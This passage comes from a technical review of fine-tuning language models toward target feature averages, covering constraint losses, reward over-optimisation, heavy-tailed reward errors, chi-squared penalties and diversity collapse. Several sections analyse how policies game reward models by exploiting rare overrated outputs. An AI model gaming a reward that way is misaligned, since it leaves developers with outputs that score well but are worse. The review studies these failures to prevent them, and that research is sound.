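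Both losses were less effective for rare outcomes. In one test, the goal was to halve an outcome's probability using batches of 100 samples. Both losses removed 80–90% of the error when the outcome's starting probability was 1%, but only about half when it was 0.1%, and they did worse for even rarer outcomes. At 0.1%, the outcome appears in about one batch in ten, so most updates contain no direct evidence about it.

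In another test, the target was an 80% probability for a rare outcome. Training reached it from starting probabilities as low as 0.1%, where the KL divergence from the original model was about 5 nats. Below 0.1%, the result of the relax loss depended on the random seed. If training drew enough examples of the outcome, the model came close to the exact solution; otherwise it barely moved. The reward loss did not move the model at all.

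The losses differed most clearly in the simulation with k features. The reward loss did well with fewer than 10 features, but with more than 30 it usually couldn't be used because the estimate of λ was infeasible. The relax loss removed most of the error with as many as 1,000 features, but it moved the trained model further from the reference model than necessary, and the excess grew in proportion to k. The relax loss did better than the reward loss even when Smith and colleagues gave the reward loss the true λ, so estimating λ was not the reward loss's only problem.

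The same limit appeared with real models of protein structure. Smith and colleagues used 99 constraints with the relax loss but had to cut them to 15 before they could estimate λ for the reward loss.

### Gender balance in Gemma's stories

Smith and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, for short children's stories about a character with a given profession. When the character was a lawyer, only 18% of the stories featured a woman. Also asking for roughly equal numbers of male and female characters reduced the imbalance across professions, but much of it remained.

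Each story scored +1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if the gender was unclear, based on a simple check of pronouns, titles and first names. The target was an average score of zero for each of eight professions. One set of added weights covered all eight, and training took 200 steps and about six hours on a single GPU.

The relax loss removed up to 94% of the imbalance. The reward loss did slightly better than GDC, which removed about 81%. Since the reward loss and GDC used the same estimate of λ, the direction of the KL divergence seems to matter only a little here. The relax loss moved the model further from its starting point, but the change was less than 0.01 nats per token, and Smith and colleagues saw no loss of quality in example stories.

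GDC also came closer to its target here than in the biography experiment, where it covered about 69% of the distance from 7.4% to 50%. The model, feature and settings all differed, so the reason is unclear.

Smith and colleagues then tested six professions left out of training. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. The exact solution would have left all six unchanged, because it alters only prompts that have a constraint. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some professions affects others in ways the developer has not specified and may not want. Developers would therefore need to measure related prompts as well as the ones they trained on.

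### Newer methods

Several papers from 2026 address the weak points in these algorithms. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) updates λ during training to shorten a model's reasoning while keeping its accuracy close to the reference model's. At each step, the algorithm measures the accuracy of both models on a batch of prompts. It raises λ if the trained model's accuracy is too far below the reference model's and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero. Since the samples come from the current policy, λ doesn't depend on a fixed sample from the reference model. The constraint is one-sided, and the objective rewards brevity rather than closeness to the reference model, so the result is not a maximum-entropy solution.

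Another approach is to reach a large λ in small steps. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) uses this approach for masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. According to the paper, reweighting samples from the original model all at once gives highly variable weights and leads to collapse. Suppose one text in 10,000 passes a test. Raising λ by 2.3 multiplies the odds of passing by 10, so four such steps bring the pass rate to about 50%. A sample of 1,000 texts from the original model would probably contain no passing text, but a sample of the same size taken after two steps would contain about ten. Because each step starts from the model trained in the previous step, errors can carry over.

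*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) derives a version with a limit on the combined size of the multipliers. This keeps them from growing without bound when a sample cannot reach the target, though the match will not be exact in that case.

Models that reason before answering pose a different difficulty, because the feature may depend only on the final answer, which the model can reach through a vast number of reasoning texts. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) point out in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* that summing over all these texts to compute the gradient is infeasible. They instead set up a game between the policy and a target distribution over answers. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the target distribution supplies a reward for each sampled response, so the developer can use standard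 reinforcement learning.

Some of the new methods need more information than an average. The fine-tuning in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) requires a fully known distribution, which it uses to calculate the correct probability of each next token. *Finetuning Generative Models to Match Feature Distributions* extends Smith and colleagues' approach from averages to the whole distribution of a feature. A developer who has only an approval rate would need to make further assumptions to use either method.

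### Why trained models miss the exact solution

The remaining gap comes partly from settings, such as GDC's early stopping rule and the weight w in the relax loss, and partly from too few examples of rare outputs. But a model can fall short even when λ is irrelevant and every training example is correct.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the requirement that every text contain the word "amazing". They generated a million texts with GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the roughly 4,600 that contained the word. These are exact samples from the ideal solution. They set aside 500 for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. When the model best predicted the validation texts, only 56% of the texts it generated contained "amazing". Further training raised the share but made the model memorise its training examples. A training set larger than these 4,100 or so examples might have produced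 better results.

The shortfall can be small when measured in nats. The ideal solution p is 5.4 nats from the original GPT-2. A model π with a pass rate of 56% can be as close as 0.58 nats to p, as measured by KL(p ‖ π). If training minimises this divergence, eliminating the remaining failures would therefore reduce it only a little further.

Writing one token at a time adds to the difficulty. Let V(s) be the average of exp(λ·φ) over all the ways the reference model might continue an unfinished text s. The exact solution gives the next token t the probability

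p(t | s) = π0(t | s) · V(s followed by t) / V(s)

To follow this formula, the model has to predict at every token how the rest of the text will affect the feature. That is fairly easy for the sex of a biography's subject, which the first pronoun usually reveals. It is harder for a word that could appear anywhere, because the model has to make the word more likely as the text nears its end. Khalifa and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that accepts or rejects each sentence according to an arbitrary code computed from its characters. If half of all sentences pass, the exact solution's KL divergence from the original model is only 0.69 nats. A language model would still have great difficulty learning it, so KL divergence doesn't measure how hard a constraint is to learn.

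Matching the average also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the distribution is right. Smith and colleagues used the relax loss to balance six kinds of animal in an image model that drew too many lions. The proportions became much more even, but some images blended several animals together, and the share of images showing none of the six rose from about 0.3% to 8%. The exact solution would have kept that share at about 0.3%, so the distortion came from training.

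After training, a developer can correct the average by discarding some outputs. If failures are discarded, the "amazing" model needs about 1.8 attempts per accepted text, compared with about 217 for the original GPT-2. For the biographies, keeping every text about a woman and a random 58% of the others would raise the share about women from 36.7% to 50%. Filtering corrects only the feature used to select texts, so any repetition or loss of quality introduced by training would remain.

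## Whether matching a reward target limits over-optimisation

A policy can match its target average score exactly and still give bad answers, because the score may not reflect the quality the developer cares about. The best-known guarantee that matching a target average also ensures quality comes from apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task such as driving from an expert's demonstrations, without being given the expert's goals.

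Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved the result in 2004. Suppose the true quality r* of a response is a weighted sum of known features, r*(y) = w·φ(y) + c, with unknown weights w. Let q be the distribution of outputs that people approved of, and let the target μ be the average of φ under q. Then any policy π that matches the target satisfies

E_π[r*] = w·μ + c = E_q[r*]

The policy is exactly as good as the approved outputs, and the developer never has to learn the weights w. If each average is off by at most ε, quality is off by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Many policies match the same averages, so Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to pick the one with maximum entropy, and used this method to model taxi drivers' routes. The guarantee holds for every policy that matches the averages, whether or not it has maximum entropy.

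The choice matters when quality is not linear in the features. Write r*(y) = w·φ(y) + c + u(y), where u is whatever the features miss. For a policy that matches the target,

E_π[r*] − E_q[r*] = E_π[u] − E_q[u]

If u always lies between −B and B, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) and the Pythagorean identity limit this gap for the exponential tilt p:

gap ≤ B·√(2·KL(q ‖ p)) = B·√(2·[KL(q ‖ π0) − KL(p ‖ π0)])

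The limit is tight when the features capture most of what separates the approved outputs from the reference model's. A developer can seldom compute the limit, because computing KL(q ‖ π0) requires the full distribution of approved outputs.

The gap can be large. In the earlier example with three replies, reply A's true value was 50 points below its score. If the approved outputs follow the "cautious" distribution, the "spread" policy has the same mean score as they do, but its true quality is 5.8 points lower.

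When a reward model's score is the only feature, u = −Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. Average quality is then lower than that of the approved outputs by E_π[Δ] − E_q[Δ], and over-optimisation is the growth of this difference during training. If the developer sets the target above the average score of any set of outputs that people have approved, there is no q to compare with and the guarantee does not apply.

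### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this growth in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

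Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gain in gold score followed these curves, where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

Both formulas rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it at n = 60,000. It peaks at d = a/(2b). Stopping 20% before or after that distance still gives 96% of the maximum gain, while going twice as far loses all of it. If real training followed this curve, a target would only need to be roughly right.

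The study gives little reason to expect a target to beat a well-chosen penalty when there is only one reward. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. A target score is another way to choose the stopping point, and it may carry over between optimisation methods better than a KL limit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, but the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

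Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality, so quality would keep rising for as long as training raised the score. Some errors must therefore become more common, or more damaging, as the score rises.

Later work has found the same pattern in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for response length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining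 the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a developer can optimise against a reward model trained on a given amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach, then did the same for the exponential tilt, which they computed directly from 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to the data, or to its square root, fitted far worse. Based on their theory, they recommend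 a KL limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many would justify about 2.3 nats more.

Those experiments computed the tilt directly, so imperfect training can't explain the slow growth. The results also imply that a target that suits one reward model may be wrong for another trained on less data.

### Stopping each reward at its peak

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested reward targets directly in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the generated line resembles the human-written one, counting synonyms as well as exact words. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines to the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and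 0 otherwise.

The researchers used the average of six other automatic metrics as a stand-in for true quality. Three measured overlap with the human line, and three measured variety or length. The researchers chose these metrics so that over-optimisation would occur, and they say the average is not a model of human preferences.

To find the targets, which they call proxy points, they trained models to maximise one reward at a time with no KL penalty. With each reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They pooled the measurements, fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards, and took its highest point. The experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The joint peak differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards are correlated, and thresholds from the joint peak worked better.

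The constrained algorithms then adjusted a multiplier for each reward throughout training. Under an equality constraint it can go negative, so that training pushes the score back down once it passes the threshold. Under a minimum it can only fall towards zero, which leaves the score free to drift upwards. The study compared five methods:

| What training maximises | Constraint on each reward | Result |
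|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum of rewards, with a KL penalty | None | Worse than the two best methods, and less stable in longer runs |
| Closeness to the thresholds, with fixed weights | None | Worse than the two best methods |
| Fixed weighted sum of rewards | At most the threshold | Stayed below the thresholds, but training was unstable |
| Closeness to the reference model | At least the threshold | Second best, with intent drifting past its threshold |
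| Closeness to the reference model | Equal to the threshold | Slightly the best at the end, with both thresholds roughly met |

The last method is the maximum-entropy method with two moment constraints. Moskovitz and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. They used ten preliminary runs each to choose the weights for ordinary training and for the method that aims for the thresholds, the same number they used to find the proxy points. When they trained for three times as long, ordinary training was less stable than the equality method.

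The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Lowering both by 10% made early progress faster, but the evaluation score levelled off lower. Raising both by 10% made the KL term ineffective, and the model over-optimised. This tolerance looks tighter than Gao's curve suggests, but 10% of a score can be a large part of the gain from training.

All of this depends on access to the true measure of quality, because the thresholds came from the same evaluation metric later used to judge the methods. The apprenticeship guarantee would require thresholds taken from the approved outputs, but those could not have supplied them, because the human lines would score about 1 on both rewards by construction. A developer with real users would have to stop training periodically to collect ratings.

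Moskovitz and colleagues greatly reduced the total computation by searching for thresholds within one run, adjusting them based on occasional evaluations. This version performed well, although one search settled on a local peak. Few pairs of thresholds were achievable in this task, so the search may have started close to good ones.

The experiment is good evidence that targets can hold several rewards near their peaks once a developer knows where those peaks are. But it used one task and one small model, GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. Both rewards also had a narrow range, so no single output could affect an average much, whereas reward-model scores often have no fixed upper limit.

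### How one rare mistake can satisfy the target

Suppose a reward model accurately scores all of the reference model's outputs except a set with a total probability of one in a million. The accurate scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outputs in the set have a true quality of 0, but the reward model scores them at 1,000. The developer sets a target of 1.

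An honest way to reach the target is to shift the whole distribution of ordinary outputs up by one point, which costs 0.5 nats. The other way is to leave ordinary outputs alone and give the mistaken ones a probability of one in a thousand. That costs

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.006 nats

The method selects the policy with the smallest KL divergence that meets the target, so it exploits the mistake. The exact solution has a multiplier of about 0.0069. It raises the true quality of ordinary outputs by 0.007 points, and the other 99% of the increase in average score comes from the mistake. Both of the usual measurements look reassuring, because the average score is on target and the KL divergence is tiny.

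A reward target limits the damage. With an ordinary penalty coefficient of β = 1, the tilt multiplies the mistaken outputs' probability by around e^1,000, and the ideal policy produces almost nothing else. With a target of 1, they make up one output in a thousand. The developer avoids a collapse but gets almost no improvement, and the mistaken outputs still become a thousand times more common, which could be serious if they are dangerous.

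Real training might not encounter the mistake for a while. A sample of 20,000 outputs from the reference model has only a 2% chance of containing an output with the mistaken score of 1,000, so an estimate of λ would usually be near 1, and training would begin by improving ordinary outputs. Once the policy produced an output with the mistaken score, that score would strongly reinforce it. An algorithm that keeps updating λ would then lower λ because the average was above the target, and the quality of ordinary outputs would fall back towards the reference model's.

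### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

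The proof uses a policy that gives a small amount of extra probability to very high scores. Suppose the reference model scores above x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Raising the total probability of scores above 1,000 to one in a thousand increases the mean score by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.013 nats. Raising the total probability of scores above a million to one in a million increases the mean by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model can be hardly any better than it.

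No exponential tilt solves the problem in this case. The normaliser Z(λ) = E_π0[exp(λ·φ)] is infinite for every positive λ, because exp(λ·φ) grows faster than the tail probability shrinks. The dual, λ·μ − ln Z(λ), is therefore minus infinity for every positive λ, and for a target above the reference mean its largest value is zero, at λ = 0. Correspondingly, policies can meet the target with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but never equal to zero. A real language model has finitely many outputs, so a tilt does exist, but as in the example above, it can have a tiny multiplier and produce almost no genuine improvement.

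Kwa and colleagues also consider an objective that levels off as the average score rises, minus a KL penalty. When errors are heavy-tailed, every near-optimal policy for that objective has roughly the reference model's quality. Once a higher score brings no benefit, a policy can improve only by reducing its KL divergence, which it can do by exploiting rare errors. A reward target has the same property, since there is no benefit to scoring above μ. In this respect, the method is more vulnerable to over-optimisation than training that always rewards a higher score.

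The opposite result holds when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, reducing β raises true quality without bound. Independence is essential because errors can average zero at every level of quality but be large only for mediocre outputs, as in an example from Kwa and colleagues. Selecting ever higher scores then stops improving quality, because the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

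To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were approximately normal. For 30,000 strings of random tokens, it was less clear whether one of the reward models' scores were normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the mean score by only about 0.02, so it is not a useful shortcut to a higher reward.

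These tests are mildly reassuring, but 16,000 samples would have less than a 2% chance of containing a one-in-a-million mistake, and the search covered only a small part of the space of strings. The tests also don't explain why Gao's curve falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality, in which case over-optimisation can happen without heavy tails.

### Capped scores and limits on their spread

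The simplest remedy is to cap the scores. The table shows the exact solution to the example for several caps, with the target still at 1.

| Highest score allowed | Share of mistaken outputs | Average true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no cap) | 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 1.6% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.009% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

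A cap of 5 almost completely solves the problem, and ordinary outputs rarely score that high. Compared with no cap, a cap of 20 raises true quality but makes mistaken outputs 25 times more common, because each one contributes less towards the target and the solution uses more of them. If those outputs are harmful, a loose cap could be worse than none.

Capping also does not correct errors at or below the cap. If 1% of the reference model's outputs are wrongly scored at 5, they still make up 11% of the policy's outputs under a cap of 5, and average true quality is 0.47. Kwa and colleagues point out a different drawback when extreme values are real. Capped rewards would give a trading system, for example, no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

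The developer can also constrain the variance. A genuine shift to a mean of 1 keeps the variance at 1, whereas exploiting the mistake raises it to about 1,000. To apply the constraint, the developer adds φ² as a second feature and requires its average to be 2, the value for a genuine shift. The multiplier on φ² is then negative, and the solution makes the mistaken outputs rarer than they were under the reference model. The φ² term also keeps the normaliser finite for heavy tails, because exp(λφ − kφ²) is bounded above for any positive k. However, the developer has to know what variance good outputs should have, and a policy that improves only some answers may need a higher variance.

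A quantile constraint depends only on whether each score passes a threshold. Suppose the developer requires half of the outputs to score above 1, compared with 16% under the reference model. By the formula for yes/no features, every passing output becomes 3.15 times as likely, whether it scores 1.1 or 1,000. The mistaken outputs therefore rise only to about three in a million, and the average quality of ordinary outputs rises by 0.62. This requires a divergence of 0.31 nats from the reference model, whereas the most efficient way to get the same gain in ordinary quality would require 0.19. An approval rate is a constraint of the same kind, so it is safer in this respect than an average reward-model score.

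### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence charges little for making a rare output much more common, because the charge grows only with the logarithm of the increase. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence as well:

½ · Σ π0(y) · (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)²

Squaring the ratio penalises large increases heavily. In the rare-mistake example, raising the probability of the mistaken outputs from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a penalty of 0.50 by this measure, compared with 0.006 nats of KL divergence.

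Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence still doesn't remove the mistake. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, raising the mean score by g requires a divergence of at least g²/(2·variance), where the variance is that of the scores under the reference model. The policy with the smallest divergence multiplies each output's probability by approximately 1 + g·(score − mean)/variance. Here the variance is 2, with ordinary outputs contributing 1 and the mistaken ones contributing 1 (one millionth of 1,000²). Each group therefore supplies about half of the increase, so a developer who made this change would get about half of the genuine improvement.

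If the mistaken outputs were a hundred times rarer, they would account for only about 1% of the increase under chi-squared divergence, but still nearly 99% under KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence fails completely only when the variance is infinite.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to DPO in a method called χPO. DPO scores a response using ln(π/π0), and χPO replaces this with π/π0 + ln(π/π0), which amounts to penalising both the χ² and KL divergences. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the ideal policy makes no output more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference model. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R/β). When R/β is 20, the limit is about 21 for χPO and almost 500 million for KL alone.

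χPO provably does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover well, without needing the data to cover every policy it might have learned. The proof assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the data, that rewards have a known limit and that the model can represent the ideal solution. The best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

In the experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three seeds.

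| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO does better at bad settings, and its advantage is very large when the penalty is weak. Part of this advantage may come from stronger restraint, since χPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. Even so, its win rate also fell after four passes at β = 0.05.

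### Weighted entropy and robust rewards

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, argue that staying close to the reference model is not enough to prevent over-optimisation, whichever divergence measures closeness. Their counterexample has three possible replies and a preference dataset in which a poor reply appears only once. If its rival is better by one point, the poor reply wins that comparison 27% of the time. They prove that in such a case DPO, SimPO and χPO (for β up to 1/3) each have about a one in ten chance or more of learning a clearly inferior policy. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the preference data in the counterexample didn't come from the reference model.

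Their alternative, POWER, combines weighted entropy with a robust reward. The weighted entropy is −Σ w(y)·π(y)·ln π(y), where w(y) is one over the response's length. The robust reward means training the policy against a reward function that fits the comparisons well but scores the policy poorly relative to a baseline. The two reduce to a single training objective. In it, a response's score is (β/|y|)·(ln π(y) + 1), the same form that a length-normalised entropy bonus gives, and an extra term raises the probability of preferred responses, which prevents a single lucky comparison from dominating training.

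POWER can still damage a good starting model when a good reply loses its only comparison. The full method, POWER-DL, therefore adds dynamic labels, gradually changing each comparison's label during training towards the value at which the model would stop learning from it. Pairs with little data reach that point before the model has changed much, while the model still learns the observed preference from pairs with plenty of data.

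Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with two sets of prompts. In the "existing" settings, the preference data came from other models. In the "own" settings, the starting model wrote the responses itself. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Preference data | DPO | χPO | SimPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing | 18.5% | 11.1% | 25.4% | 31.5% |
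| HelpSteer2, own | 40.9% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, existing | 22.5% | 13.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, own | 44.2% | 44.3% | 43.2% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL had the highest win rate in every row, though χPO narrowly beat it on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, in the second setting. χPO did about as well as DPO or slightly better when the starting model had written the responses, and much worse when it hadn't, as one would expect from the assumption in its guarantee. POWER-DL roughly maintained or improved the models' accuracy on school mathematics, while SimPO sharply reduced it in one setting.

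The gains are substantial, but they concern errors caused by having too few comparisons. POWER-DL learns from a fixed set of responses, so it never searches for strange text that a reward model overrates, and we can't tell from these results how it would handle a mistaken score of 1,000. It also doesn't set a target average. To match one, a developer would have to combine POWER-DL's robust reward with a moment constraint, and would still need to find the target at which quality peaks.

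## Whether it prevents diversity collapse

A target average limits how far training pushes the score, but it doesn't fix how many different responses the policy uses to reach that average. The exact maximum-entropy solution can be narrow, and imperfect training can make the policy narrower still. If the exact solution is narrow, a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

### When the exact solution is narrow

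The exponential tilt gives the relative odds of any two responses in closed form, because the normaliser Z cancels:

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that the best possible policy under common settings often has almost no variety. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.1, a perfect training run with β = 0.001, a value in common use, would make the higher-scoring response e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other.

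*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response keeps a non-zero probability. The proof is correct, but a non-zero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴⁴, and a response that unlikely will never be sampled in practice.

Responses with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, whatever the penalty's weight β. Correct answers usually have equal scores when a checker marks answers as right or wrong, so a correct solution that the reference model rarely finds stays rare relative to a common one. Reversing the penalty to KL(π0 ‖ π) gives a different family of solutions, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that it also leaves these odds unchanged.

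When both the scores and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely after training. In one simulation, a common response scored 0.75 and a rarer one scored 1.0, and their reference log-probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the more likely response changed from the common one at β = 0.15 to the rarer one at β = 0.10.

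Setting a target average instead of β avoids the astronomical odds in most cases. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and score 0.9 and 1.0. A target of 0.98 gives the better one 80% of the probability, which corresponds to β = 0.072. To get the same odds as β = 0.001, the developer would have to set a target within about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ of the maximum. A high target still narrows the output, as in the earlier example with four replies, but it is easier to notice that a target is close to the maximum than that β is too small. Setting a target doesn't change the odds between equally scored replies.

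### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the exact solution is spread out. The developer picks a score threshold for a good response. In each batch, the algorithm finds the good response z that is most likely under the reference model, and replaces the reward of every good response y with

r(z) + β·(ln π0(z) − ln π0(y))

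Rewards below the threshold stay the same. Substituting the new reward into the tilt formula cancels π0(y), so all good responses become equally likely. For example, if two correct answers have reference probabilities of 9% and 1% and β is 0.1, the rarer one receives a reward of 1.22 instead of 1, which makes it as likely as the other.

The first test of MARA was a task with two right answers. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, had to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either answer. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which was the more likely answer before training. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often, and they were correct as often as the runs with ordinary training.

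This experiment is better evidence for the remedy than for the diagnosis. Since both answers earn the same reward, the exact solution under ordinary training would have kept the starting model's odds between them. Runs that settled on 2 moved away from that solution, so at least some of the collapse must have come from training.

The second test started with Qwen3-1.7B and used open-ended requests. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that compare each response with other responses to the same prompt.

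| | Score from the training reward model | Score from another reward model | Variety of phrases | Variety by embedding | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

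The standard error in the last column is about 0.25, so only the version with the reversed penalty shows a gain in distinct answers that is distinguishable from noise. On the embedding measure, which compares responses by meaning, neither version recovered the starting model's variety.

In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4–12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm for the same number of evaluations. Broader structural variety was about the same.

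MARA has a drawback that these tests were unlikely to reveal. Above the threshold, the added reward exactly cancels the reference model's part of the KL penalty, leaving an entropy bonus. In the exact solution, a strange string that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold is therefore as likely as a good answer. This is harmless when the only passing answers are "1" and "2", but for long texts scored by a reward model it brings back the problem of starting from all strings. The strange strings would affect training only if the policy happened to produce them.

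A moment constraint is simpler when a developer can name the kinds of answer to balance. For example, requiring half the integers to be 1 would solve the first task without changing any rewards.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want a policy to reproduce the split in people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, the policy should suggest coffee 60% of the time. They require this only for prompts where the answer is a matter of taste or opinion.

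In the standard reward model, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies these odds by the reference model's own. Suppose people's odds of preferring coffee to tea are 1.5, but the reference model suggests tea 99 times as often as coffee. The trained policy's odds of suggesting coffee are then 1.5 × 1/99, so it suggests coffee only 1.5% of the time even though most people prefer it. This bias occurs even if the reward model is perfect, and Xiao and colleagues call its extreme form preference collapse. A small β distorts the odds differently. If the reference model suggests both drinks equally often and β = 0.1, the odds for coffee are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy rarely suggests tea.

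They prove that, apart from terms that make no difference, the only regulariser that reproduces the reward model's preferences is entropy with a coefficient of 1. The solution is the exponential tilt of the uniform distribution with λ = 1. Because this drops the reference model, it can lead to unnatural text. The text produced by OPT-1.3B, an open model, had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. Their practical version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to text to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and applies a KL penalty to the rest.

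They drew two responses to each prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preference. The practical version reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B (about 41%). The reduction on Llama-2-7B was smaller when β was 0.1, from 1.53 to 1.33.

These are clear improvements, but a divergence of 1.57 nats is still large. A policy that always chose a response that the reward model predicts only 21% of people would prefer would have the same divergence. The divergence is large partly because the probabilities of two long texts usually differ enormously, whatever opinions they express. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, and suggest that differences in length may be responsible. If the aim is for 60% of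 suggestions to be coffee, a moment constraint on a classifier's label is closer to that aim than matching the probabilities of individual texts.

### QEMPO and Soft Preference Learning

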